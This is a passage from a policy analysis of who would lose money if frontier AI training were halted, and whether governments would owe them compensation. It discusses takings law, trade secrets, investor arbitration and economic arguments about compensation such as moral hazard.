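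A minimum-payment tariff makes a data center pay for most of the capacity it reserved, even if that capacity goes unused. Ohio's regulators approved one for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centers that need more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of their reserved capacity for up to 12 years, including four years in which their demand builds up. They must also show that they can afford this, and must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

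Under these terms, a data center that reserved 100 megawatts and then used only 40 after a halt would still pay for 85. If the network costs $8,000 per megawatt each month, the data center would pay $680,000 a month instead of $320,000, leaving others to cover $120,000 instead of $480,000. The tariff also seems to have discouraged speculative requests. AEP Ohio reported that data center requests fell from more than 30 gigawatts to about 13 after it introduced the new terms.

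AEP Ohio's tariff covers only power lines, because the company does not own power plants in Ohio. In November 2025, Virginia's regulators approved terms for the utility Dominion Energy that also cover generation. From 2027, large new users must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and at least 60% of the generation capacity. Maleyev (2026), an economist at the accounting firm KPMG, notes that many utilities now require data centers to pledge funds.

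These tariffs can't protect customers from every loss. A plant may outlast the contract that helps pay for it. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulators allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas plants, mainly to serve Hyperion, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Meta's contract runs for 15 years, but the plants could run for twice as long. Minimum payments also fail to protect customers if the data center's owner goes bankrupt, which is most likely in a halt that hits the whole industry. If the owner does pay, the loss shifts to the owner and possibly its lenders. A neocloud that owes $680,000 a month for power capacity it can't use has less money left to repay its loans.

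Electricity customers, however, would benefit from slower growth in demand. Power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year at PJM, the grid operator for 65 million people in 13 states. Brookings attributes nearly two-thirds of that increase to data centers. The part attributed to data centers is about $8 billion, or roughly $125 per person in the region, though businesses pay some of it.

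A halt would not undo all of this. Chips switched from training to inference would use about as much electricity as before. Relief would come mainly from new data centers not being built, and it would take time to reach household bills because grid operators arrange supply in advance. Ordering data centers to shut down would cut demand at once but leave the most unused equipment for others to pay for.

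Customers would also save on building work. Oxford Economics reports that construction costs in Pittsburgh, Baltimore and Dallas rose more than 7% in a year, compared with a national average of 3.9%, and attributes part of the pressure to data centers. If fewer data centers were built, electricians would have more time for homes, schools and factories. Part of the premium electricians lost would therefore be a saving for their other customers.

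### Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

A halt agreed between the United States and China would also cost countries that had little say in it. South Korea exported about $173 billion of chips in 2025, nearly a quarter of its total exports. Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). If a halt cut chip exports by 30%, South Korea would lose about $52 billion in export revenue, equal to nearly 3% of GDP. GDP would fall by less than that, because chip makers would also import fewer machines and materials.

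South Korea went through something similar in 2023, when a collapse in memory prices cut its chip exports by about 24%. The economy still grew by 1.4%, but Samsung's losses were so large that it paid no Korean corporate tax the next year. The country depends more on chips now, so a fall of the same size would hurt more. But inference also needs a lot of memory, so some of the demand would remain. Where lower prices caused the loss, buyers of phones and computers would gain much of what South Korea lost.

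Taiwan is the most exposed of the three. Chips, computers and other electronics make up well over half of its exports, and demand for AI hardware helped its economy grow by more than 8% in 2025. TSMC makes chips for nearly every major designer, so it would lose orders no matter which designer a halt hurt most. It could use some of the spare capacity to make chips for phones and cars, but these often need older or different production lines, and few sell for as much as an AI chip.

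The Netherlands is exposed mainly through one company, ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML sold €32.7 billion of equipment and services in 2025. That equals almost 3% of Dutch GDP, but much of the money goes to suppliers abroad, such as the German optics company Zeiss. ASML ended the year with €38.8 billion of orders, more than a year's sales, which would reduce its losses if customers didn't cancel. But chip makers with spare capacity don't need new machines, so ASML's sales could fall further than theirs and stay low for longer.

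### Slower replacement of workers by AI

A halt would let some workers keep their jobs longer. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 6% to 7% of American workers, or roughly 11 million people, over about ten years. That is about 1.1 million a year. If a two-year halt reduced this pace by a quarter, it would delay about 550,000 job losses. That is more than twice the estimated number of data center builders, many of whom would find other work.

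The quarter is only a guess, and the number could be much lower. Soto and colleagues found in July 2026 that AI had not yet caused broad displacement, though early evidence suggested that companies were hiring fewer young people. Employers have also barely begun to use what existing models can do, and a halt would not stop them from using more of it. If rents for computing fell by 27% to 47%, as in the earlier model, today's AI would become cheaper to run, and some companies might replace workers sooner. The workers most likely to benefit from a halt are those whose jobs only a more capable model could do.

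## When the law obliges a government to pay

A government that orders a halt would not automatically owe compensation to the people who lose money as a result. In the United States, the main legal basis for a claim is the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". The clause would apply even if the halt came from a treaty, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Owners who sue can usually seek only money, not an order stopping the measure. Their chances depend heavily on whether the government seized their property or only restricted its use, even if the loss is the same.

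### Seizing property

The clearest recent case is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep raisin prices stable, a federal program made growers hand over part of their crop without payment, 47% in one year and 30% in the next. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the family and held that the government must pay when it takes goods, just as when it takes land.

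The growers had a right to any profit left over when the government sold their raisins, but the Court held that this did not make the seizure lawful. A government that confiscated AI chips and promised the owners a share of future rent would therefore still have to pay for the chips. The Court also accepted that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much without creating the same duty to pay. This gives a government a strong financial reason to restrict chips rather than confiscate them.

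When a government takes property, it usually owes the market value at that time. The chip in the earlier example was worth $18,000 without a halt and $10,000 with one. If the government banned training first and seized the chip a year later, it could argue that it owed only the lower value. The owner would reply that courts generally ignore a fall in value caused by the same project that the property is taken for. The result would depend on whether a judge saw the ban and the seizure as one project.

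A government must also pay when it takes over a business temporarily. In 1943, the U.S. government seized coal mines and ran them to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later held that it owed compensation to one operator, Pewee Coal. Ramzanali's idea of turning stranded data centers into a public cloud would therefore require the government to buy or lease them.

Even small intrusions can be takings. In *Loretto* (1982), the Court required payment when New York made landlords accept cable television equipment that filled at most one and a half cubic feet. A law that let inspectors permanently install their own monitoring devices in data centers might be a taking too, though the payment would be tiny. The government could probably avoid a taking by requiring owners to install the devices themselves, as landlords must with smoke detectors. Visits by inspectors are unlikely to be takings,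 since the Court said in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that ordinary health and safety inspections generally are not.

### Restricting what owners may do

Until 1922, most lawyers thought the Takings Clause covered only seizures and their equivalents. That year the Court ruled that a regulation can also be a taking if it "goes too far", but it has never specified when that happens. Since *Penn Central* (1978), a case about New York City's decision to block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, courts have weighed three factors. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, lists them as the loss of economic value, the interference with reasonable expectations behind an investment, and the "character" of the government's action, meaning how closely it resembles a seizure. He adds that the last factor's meaning is often mysterious.

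The size of the loss depends on what the court compares it with:

loss of value = (value before − value after) ÷ value before

In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt campus, a halt reduced the value of the equipment from $16.8 billion to $8.84 billion, a loss of about 47%. Courts usually look at the property as a whole, so they would probably not treat the loss as 100% just because the halt ended the owner's right to train models. New York City won in *Penn Central* partly because the railroad could still use the terminal.

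Land that loses all its value is an exception. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later a new law forbade him to build on them. A trial court found that the lots had become worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had to pay in such a case, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited what the owner wanted to do. A legislature cannot remove this duty simply by declaring the use harmful.

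The Court said that if a nuclear power plant turned out to sit on an earthquake fault, the government could order its removal without compensating the owner. Supporters of a halt might cite this example. Opponents would answer that nuisance law clearly covers a reactor on a fault, but no court has treated training an AI model as a nuisance.

A bigger difficulty for AI companies is that the *Lucas* rule protects land. The U.S. Supreme Court said that owners of other property should expect that a new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only profitable use is to be sold or manufactured for sale. Chips and model files are not land, and the land under a data center would usually keep some value for other uses.

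### Breweries, eagle feathers and gold mines

Kansas banned the production of alcoholic drinks in 1881. Peter Mugler's brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer but no more than $2,500 for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Kansas owed him nothing for the difference, because the state had prohibited a use it considered harmful and had not taken the brewery for itself.

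A federal judge had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, in *State of Kansas v. Walruff*. He argued that the ban did more than incidentally reduce a brewer's profits, because it directly removed the valuable use of the brewer's property for the public's benefit. AI developers could make the same argument. The U.S. Supreme Court later moved away from the idea that *Mugler* depended on the harmfulness of beer. In *Lucas*, it repeated its newer explanation, that such bans were reasonable means to a broad public benefit and applied to all similar property. Under that reading, a judge could reject a compensation claim over a halt without deciding how dangerous AI is.

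In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a ban on selling artifacts made with the feathers of eagles and other protected birds, which applied even to feathers obtained before the birds were protected. The Court found no taking because traders could still keep, move or give away their artifacts, and perhaps charge people to see them. It called lost future profits "a slender reed" for a claim, since courts are not especially good at predicting them. This reasoning would badly weaken a claim from an AI developer, whose value consists largely of expected profits from models it has yet to train.

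The wartime closure of gold mines is the closest parallel to a halt in frontier AI development. In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered all but the smallest nonessential gold mines to close within 60 days, so that miners and equipment could move to mines producing copper and other metals the military needed. The order lasted until June 1945, but fewer miners than hoped moved to those mines. The owners sued for compensation and won in a lower court, and the government estimated it might owe $30 million to $60 million.

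The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), almost 16 years after the order. It reasoned that the government had not occupied the mines and had no use for the gold. It also stressed that the restrictions were temporary and minor compared with the demands made on soldiers in war. Justice Harlan dissented because he thought the order had much the same effect as a seizure. Judges might agree with him more readily about an indefinite halt in peacetime.

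For a temporary halt, the government could also rely on *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But the land was still there when the ban ended, whereas a chip with a five-year working life would lose more than half of that life if it stood idle for 32 months.

| Precedent | Training banned, inference allowed | Chips moved to monitored sites | Use of a model forbidden |
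|---|---|---|---|
| Breweries | Close: the owner keeps the equipment but loses its best use | Weaker: Mugler kept possession of his brewery | Close, since the state banned a use it thought harmful |
| Feathers | Chip owners keep more than the traders did, because they can also sell | Weaker: the traders' right to possess their goods was crucial | Close, though a model that nobody may run has little other use |
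| Gold mines | Close for a temporary halt, less so for an indefinite one | Weaker: nobody removed the mining equipment by force | Helpful if the ban is temporary |

### A training ban, moved chips and a forbidden model

An owner whose chips could still run inference would probably lose a takings case. The largest loss in the earlier estimates was 72%, and Mugler received nothing for a loss of 75%. In *Hadacheck* (1915), the Court let Los Angeles close a brickyard although the owner said the land's value would fall from $800,000 to $60,000. A court would also consider what the owner expected when buying the chips. Someone who bought them after September 2026, when the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown, could hardly claim that restrictions were unexpected. Someone who bought in 2022 would have a better argument, but those chips would have little value left.

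Moving chips is a harder case. Under MIRI's draft treaty, owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, according to notes on the draft published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by two of MIRI's leaders. The notes describe this as a light burden because cloud customers already use chips remotely.

A court might not consider moving the chips such a light burden. If owners could choose among commercial sites and sell their chips whenever they liked, the rule would resemble an ordinary safety regulation. If officials collected the chips and decided who could touch them, the owners would have lost possession, as the raisin growers did. Letting the owners use the chips remotely might then reduce what the government owed, but not remove its duty to pay. If a company kept all the income from its chips, a fair payment might cover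 little more than transport, rent for the new space and the income lost during the move.

According to the notes, gathering chips in known places would also make it easier to destroy them if a country kept violating the treaty. American courts have sometimes let governments destroy dangerous property without paying for it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to cut down diseased cedar trees that threatened nearby apple orchards. Under *Mugler*, a state may also destroy property that its owner used illegally. But a company that had obeyed every rule would have a much better claim to compensation if it lost its chips because its government violated the treaty.

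A developer comes closest to a total loss when the government forbids anyone to run its model. The developer of a model that cost $1 billion to train might still be able to study it but could not earn much from it. Under the *Lucas* remark about personal property, the developer would still probably receive no compensation. The alcohol cases support the same conclusion, since the Court upheld a federal ban on selling liquor that producers had made before the law passed. If the government instead took a copy of the model and used it for its own purposes, the developer could argue that the government had seized its property.

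### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. AI companies rely heavily on trade secrets. Musser explains that copyright probably doesn't cover a model's weights, because a mathematical process, not a human author, produces them, and that patents cover only some AI inventions. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public.

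The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to give research data to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could then use the data when considering competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but it found a possible taking only for data that companies submitted while the law promised to keep it secret. The Court also approved a requirement that companies seek payment through arbitration before going to court.

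In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients in their products, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought disclosure would destroy the entire secret and was therefore a taking under the total-loss rule. The other thought that rule covered only land, but found a taking under the *Penn Central* test.

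A halt on training would not by itself affect trade secrets. Plan A would require companies to publish their AI research, which makes it more vulnerable to a takings claim than MIRI's stricter proposal. Musser recommends that regulators avoid promising secrecy and set up an arbitration process for claims. Avoiding such promises might not be enough, because some scholars think the government cannot require companies to give up their secrets in return for a license.

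xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested similar arguments against a much milder law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train generative AI systems available to the public. The summaries must cover at least 12 topics, including the sources of the data and whether they contain copyrighted material. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing among other things that the law would take its trade secrets without payment.

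On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law for xAI while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But xAI had mostly described general industry practice and had not shown that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that an appeals court heard xAI's case on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later.

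LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published summaries under the law. Publishing the methods behind a frontier model would harm them far more than publishing summaries. A company fighting a rule requiring that could describe the particular methods it would have to reveal and name competitors that would benefit, which would make its claim much stronger than xAI's was in March.

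### Germany's nuclear exit

German law can require payment even when the state seizes nothing. A 2002 law capped how much more electricity each nuclear reactor could produce. In late 2010, the government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. A few months later, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, parliament reversed the extension and set closing dates, the last in 2022. The power companies E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the new law.

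Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in December 2016 that the nuclear phase-out was not an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing. The state also did not owe the companies the profits from the 12 extra years of operation, because those years came from a political decision rather than the companies' own investment. But the court found two parts of the phase-out law unfair. RWE and Vattenfall could not generate all the electricity they had been allotted in 2002 before their reactors had to close. The law also left some companies without compensation for money they had spent on their reactors during the months when the extension was in force.

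The court intervened again in 2020 because the legislature's first remedy was inadequate. In March 2021, the government agreed to pay about €2.43 billion: €1.425 billion to Vattenfall, €880 million to RWE, €80 million to EnBW and €42.5 million to E.ON. Most of the money was for electricity the companies could no longer produce, which the settlement valued at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. Payments for wasted investment were much smaller. Germany's larger payments for closing coal plants came from negotiations rather than a court order.

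The ruling suggests how a similar court might treat a halt to AI development. Suppose a government approves a $5 billion training run, and the developer has spent $2 billion when a halt begins four months later. The developer would have a fairly strong claim to the $2 billion, minus whatever it could recover by reusing the chips and data, but a weak claim to the profits it expected from the finished model. A company that had spent the same amount without an official promise would have a weaker claim to recover it.

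Specific promises also matter in American law. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress then changed the rules, and the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. An AI company that had leased federal land on the condition that it could train models there might have a similar claim, though general speeches in favor of AI investment would not be enough to support one.

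### Foreign investors and arbitration

Many treaties allow foreign investors to bring claims against a government before international arbitrators instead of its own courts. These treaties usually prohibit expropriation without compensation and promise "fair and equitable treatment". A purely American company could not bring such a claim against the United States, but a foreign shareholder or chip maker sometimes could.

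In 2012, the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall sued Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty over the nuclear exit. Its claim grew to more than €6 billion with interest. In the 2021 settlement, Vattenfall received less than a quarter of what it had claimed. It dropped the case as part of that settlement, so the arbitrators never decided whether Germany owed it anything. The arbitration may have strengthened Vattenfall's bargaining position, but RWE, a German company that could not bring such a case, was also paid for its unused electricity.

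RWE and another German company, Uniper, brought arbitration claims under the same treaty in 2021 over a Dutch law that bans burning coal for electricity from 2030. Both had opened large coal plants in the Netherlands a few years before the law passed. RWE sought about €1.4 billion. In 2022, Uniper agreed to drop its case as a condition of its rescue by the German government. RWE withdrew in 2023 after Germany's highest civil court ruled against such arbitration within the European Union.

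In 2022, the District Court of The Hague held that the Netherlands owed the companies no compensation, because they could have foreseen measures against coal emissions when they invested and the law gave them about ten years to adapt, for example by burning other fuels. An AI halt that took effect within weeks would give owners a much stronger case for compensation, although most chips would be obsolete after ten years anyway.

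Arbitrators ruled on the merits in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of cigarette packs and had limited each brand to a single variety. Philip Morris withdrew seven of its 13 products and claimed about $22 million. In 2016, the tribunal rejected the claim and ordered the company to pay $7 million of Uruguay's legal costs. It held that a government may protect public health through reasonable, nondiscriminatory rules without paying for the resulting losses, and that Uruguay had never promised to leave its tobacco rules unchanged. One arbitrator partly dissented because he considered the single-variety rule arbitrary.

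How this would apply to AI depends on the treaty. South Korea's SK Hynix is building a chip-packaging plant in Indiana, and the trade agreement between South Korea and the United States allows arbitration. But under that agreement, nondiscriminatory safety rules count as expropriation only in rare cases. The United States could also declare that a halt protected its essential security interests, and the arbitrators would have to accept that defense.

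Smaller countries that host foreign-owned data centers may have signed treaties without such protection. Defending against even a weak claim can be expensive for them, and Uruguay paid for its defense partly with money from Michael Bloomberg's foundation. A country would take a greater legal risk if it stopped foreign companies from training models while letting domestic companies continue.

### When companies stop voluntarily

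A company that stops training by its own choice has no takings claim, because the government has not taken or restricted anything. Anthropic, for example, cannot claim compensation from the government for its six-week delay. Companies that stopped because officials threatened them with a law might argue that their choice was not free, but they would have to prove that the threat was close to an order.

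A company that decided by itself to stop would still have to keep its contracts, even if they excused it after a government ban. If it had promised to rent $2 billion of computing a year for five years and stopped paying after two, the cloud company could sue for the remaining $6 billion, minus what the cloud company earned by renting that computing to others.

Shareholders who sued the directors would find it harder to win. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision in good faith and had no personal stake in it. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. Once such a company is listed on a stock exchange, shareholders can sue over how the directors struck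 that balance only if they own at least $2 million of its shares, or 2% of the company if that is less.

Investors would have a stronger case if the company had misled them. Suppose it sold shares while promising a new model by spring, although its directors had already decided to delay the model for a year. Buyers could then seek damages for the fall in the share price when the truth came out.

If competing developers agreed to stop training, customers or suppliers might sue them for restricting competition, and American antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses. The developers could argue that the agreement made the public safer, but American courts generally don't accept safety as a defense when competitors agree to restrict output. The developers would be much better protected if Congress ordered the halt or exempted their agreement from antitrust law.

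## Whether compensation is justified, and how much

American law would let the government halt frontier training without paying most of the people who lost money, but legislators could still decide to pay them. The arguments about when to compensate people come mostly from older disputes over land, taxes and pollution, and they lead to quite different answers for a chip owner, an electrician and a patient waiting for a drug.

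### Could the winners repay the losers?

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests for policies that help some people and hurt others. A policy passes Kaldor's test if the winners could repay the losers in full and still be better off. Suppose a halt is worth $100 billion to the public because it avoids danger, but costs investors $60 billion and workers $10 billion. The halt passes because the public could pay them the full $70 billion and still be $30 billion better off.

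But the test doesn't require the winners to pay anything, so a halt can pass it and still leave the workers $10 billion poorer. Kaldor thought that whether to pay was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, starts from a similar idea of efficiency but gives a reason for actually paying compensation. By paying, a society shows that it considers a measure worth its full cost and isn't using it to take from a minority. The claim to compensation therefore gets stronger as the measure's benefits become more doubtful. This matters for AI because people disagree widely about the danger. Someone who expects a catastrophe may see compensation as a reward for recklessness, while a halt without compensation looks like confiscation to someone who sees little danger.

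### Fairness and demoralization

Michelman, a law professor at Harvard, compares three quantities. The *efficiency gain* is the benefit of a measure minus the losses it inflicts. *Settlement costs* are the time and effort needed to agree on payments, but not the payments themselves, which are transfers. *Demoralization costs* are the distress of people who learn that they will get nothing, plus the output lost because they, and others who fear the same treatment, work and invest less.

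Suppose a halt has an efficiency gain of $50 billion, settling the claims would cost $8 billion, and refusing to pay would cost $20 billion in demoralization. The government should halt and pay. If demoralization would cost only $5 billion, it should halt and not pay. If the efficiency gain were only $6 billion and the other figures were the same as in the first case, it should not halt.

Nobody can measure demoralization directly, because people who expect payment have an incentive to exaggerate it. Michelman suggests that deliberate losses discourage people more than accidents do, because people can insure against an earthquake but stay anxious if a majority might single them out. He doesn't claim to have evidence for this. Investors in AI did not seem very discouraged in November 2026, when they paid about $81 billion for Anthropic shares two months after Amodei had called for a slowdown.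 But perhaps they didn't believe that governments would act.

Michelman also offers a test of fairness, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. A refusal to pay is fair if the losers could see that a general practice of refusing such claims leaves people like them at less risk in the long run than a practice of paying. Governments might have to abandon useful projects if they paid every claim, but refusing all of them would sometimes ruin people.

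Both approaches usually favor payment when a loss is large, easy to measure and concentrated on a few people. The case for payment is weaker when many people share the burden, or when those who lose also benefit or had enough influence to win concessions. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions when nobody notices the person who loses. Michelman's example is the owner of a small hunting camp who is forced to close it after officials ban travel across the surrounding wilderness. A calculating official might keep the case quiet to save money, but fairness requires payment. A small supplier that failed during a halt could be in the same position.

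### Payment as the price of reform

A more practical argument for compensation is that without it, the losers may stop the reform. Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2021) point out that losers can often do this even when the winners gain more than the losers lose. Trebilcock's *Dealing with Losers* includes among the losers people who made investments that the old policy deliberately encouraged. These would include companies that built data centers in return for tax breaks.

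Britain's abolition of slavery is the starkest example of how compensation can make a reform possible and still go to those who deserve it least. Trebilcock recounts in *The political economy of policy transitions* that the 1833 act set aside £20 million for slave owners, almost 40% of the government's budget. The act immediately freed only children under six and made the others "apprentices" for several more years. Many abolitionists accepted these terms because they needed the support of the House of Lords, where plantation owners were powerful. The people who had been enslaved received no compensation.

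Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, raises two objections to compensation. It can buy off opposition to a bad reform as well as a good one, especially if only influential losers get paid. It also encourages lobbying, because a company will try harder to win a subsidy if it expects compensation when the subsidy ends.

### A refund that makes a bad project pay

The main economic argument against full payment concerns moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will cover the loss. Suppose a data center costs 100 to build. It will be worth 120 if no halt comes and 40 if one does, and the chance of a halt is 30%. Its expected worth is:

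0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 40 = 96

That is less than it costs, so nobody should build it. Now suppose the government promises that investors will get their 100 back if a halt comes. The expected return becomes:

0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 114

The investor builds and expects a profit of 14. Taxpayers face a 30% chance of having to cover a shortfall of 60, which costs them 18 on average, so society as a whole loses 4. The loss can be much greater, because an investor with a full refund cannot lose money. At a 90% chance of a halt, the data center would be worth only 48 on average, but the investor would still expect to get back 102 and build it.

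| Share of the shortfall that taxpayers cover | Investor's expected return | Average cost to taxpayers | Does the investor build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 0 | No |
| 20% | 99.6 | 3.6 | No |
| 50% | 105 | 9 | Yes |
| 100% | 114 | 18 | Yes |

The classic version of this argument comes from Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*. They found that if an owner's choices don't affect whether the government takes the land, paying nothing is efficient and paying its full value is not. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Regulatory Takings*, set out the reasoning in formulas. Let x be the amount an owner invests, V(x) the value of the result if the government leaves it alone, and p the chance that the government takes it and the owner loses everything. Leaving aside what the public gains from the taking, society does best when x maximizes:

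(1 − p)V(x) − x

An owner who will receive V(x) either way maximizes V(x) − x instead, as though the risk did not exist. If V(x) is 20√x and p is 30%, society's best investment is 49, but the owner invests 100. The extra 51 adds only 42 to the expected value.

Paying nothing removes this moral hazard, but so does paying any fixed sum. If the owner will receive 140 after a taking whether they invested 49 or 100, investing the extra 51 brings no extra compensation. Moral hazard is therefore an argument against payments that grow with the investment, and a government worried about fairness can still pay generously. Blume and Rubinfeld (1998) similarly argue in *Compensation for Takings* that the form of payment should depend on how much owners can influence the measured loss. A company could easily inflate the expected profits of a model it never trained, but would find it hard to inflate a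 count of the chips it owned on a past date.

If the size of an investment affects the government's decision, paying nothing might also lead owners to overbuild in order to make a halt too expensive. Miceli and Segerson show that a fixed payment equal to the value of the efficient investment removes this motive too. Kaplow doubts that one owner's building often changes a government's decision, since most regulations cover a whole class of activity. His reasoning applies less to AI, where a handful of developers use a large share of the computing power.

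Another argument for compensation is that a government might halt development too readily if it could ignore private losses. Blume and colleagues call this fiscal illusion and concede that it may justify compensation. Kaplow replies that governments don't receive the benefits of their policies either, so it isn't obvious that they act too often. Officials who ordered a halt would face angry investors at once, but nobody could show them that they had prevented a catastrophe.

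Miceli and Segerson propose a compromise in which the government pays in full for an inefficient regulation and nothing for an efficient one. To apply this to an AI halt, a court would have to decide how dangerous AI is, which is what people disagree about.

### How a cutoff date and partial payment help

With a cutoff date, the government compensates only investments made before the risk of a halt became widely known. Anyone who considers investing in the data center after that date faces an expected worth of 96 and doesn't invest. Paying for earlier investments does little harm, because hardly anyone was counting on compensation when they invested. Good projects still go ahead without a promise of payment. For example, one that would be worth 130 without a halt has an expected worth of 103.

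The cutoff date fails if the government announces it in advance. An investor who can still qualify by ordering chips before the cutoff faces the 114 again and will hurry to order. It also fails if investors don't believe the government will stick to it. As Kaplow notes, if a government keeps promising one thing and doing another, people will eventually expect what it does. If officials compensated latecomers after one halt, investors would ignore the cutoff for the next.

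Partial payment doesn't depend on a date. In the example, the investor stays out if payment covers less than 22% of the shortfall. But any payment makes some bad projects attractive. Without payment, an investor would build a project like this one only if it would be worth at least 126 without a halt. Covering half the shortfall lowers that minimum to 113, and covering all of it lowers it to 100. If projects were spread evenly between 100 and 126, half payment would cause a quarter of the waste of full payment.

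Compensating owners for half their loss leaves them with the other half, which a large company can bear more easily than a small supplier. Private insurance could cover the rest, but owners and their insurers would still ignore whatever part of the loss the public will cover. Kaplow (1989), in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, finds government relief inefficient even when private insurance has moral hazard problems of its own.

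### Is a halt like a flood?

Kaplow made the broader case in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), arguing that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty. People build less on a flood plain if they expect to bear the damage themselves. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects no compensation after a ban will make less of a product that might turn out to be harmful. Kaplow even sees a case for charging manufacturers for harm done before the ban if the product was hazardous all along.

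He also rejects the argument that owners relied on the old rules. He considers it circular, because nobody could reasonably expect payment if governments never paid. He insists that governments treat gains like losses. By that standard, a government that compensated chip owners should consider taxing inference customers, whose savings from lower rents would equal about two-thirds of the owners' loss.

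Owners can protect themselves in other ways. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a proposal by several scholars to abolish compensation for seized property and let owners buy private insurance. Insuring against an AI halt would be difficult, because every insured company would file a claim in the same week. Spreading investments works better. Someone who owned shares in both chip makers and software companies in September 2026 lost money on the chip makers but gained on some of the software companies.

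Kaplow acknowledges that the comparison with floods has limits. It assumes that the policy is a good one. If a government bans a safe product, the fear of such bans discourages useful work. Unlike floods, governments can also abuse their power against unpopular groups. Kaplow wrote in 2003 that readers had often overlooked the qualifications in his 1986 article, and partly blamed his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

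### Investors and developers who saw it coming

Michelman arrives at something like a cutoff date on grounds of fairness alone. He imagines someone who buys scenic land beside a highway while the public debates banning construction there. The price already reflects the risk, so the buyer has little more claim to a refund than the holder of a losing sweepstakes ticket. The same is true of people who bought AI shares after the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, though a halt would go further than a slowdown.

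A warning alone shouldn't defeat a claim for compensation. Michelman describes an official who wants cheap land for a future highway and keeps builders away by reminding them of the plan for ten years. A government could likewise threaten a halt every year and then refuse all claims. It would be fairer to treat claimants as warned once a bill has a real chance of passing than after a speech or a nonprofit's draft treaty.

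Developers that called their own technology dangerous have a further weakness in their claim to compensation. Michelman says that opening a brickworks beside people's homes is a little like theft, and that closing it only makes the owner return what he took from his neighbors. But he ranks the uncompensated closing of the Los Angeles brickyard among "the most violently offensive decisions", because the yard was there before the city grew around it.

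An AI developer looks more like the newcomer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who have said AI could cause a catastrophe. A company that foresaw the danger and kept building has a weak claim to the profits it expected from its next model. It has a better claim for losses on its current models, since a warning about future systems doesn't mean today's are harmful.

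However, reducing a company's compensation because it warned of dangers would be unwise. Developers often learn of dangers before anyone else, and this would discourage them from disclosing what they find. A public cutoff date avoids this problem because it applies equally to companies that gave warnings and those that did not.

### Workers with no say

Workers have a stronger claim than shareholders under most of these tests. An apprentice electrician can't spread risk across trades the way a shareholder can spread it across a few hundred companies. Workers also had less influence than Meta or Nvidia over whether a halt happened and on what terms. *Transition Policy for Climate Change Mitigation* (2018) lists workers and their communities separately from the owners of business assets when it identifies who loses, and the same division makes sense here.

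Kaplow's comparison with market risk suggests an objection to special compensation for workers. An electrician who loses a job because of a glut of data centers gets ordinary unemployment insurance, and it isn't clear why one who loses the same job because of a halt should get more. Michelman would answer that the government chose to impose the second loss. A government could also avoid the question by improving help for both electricians.

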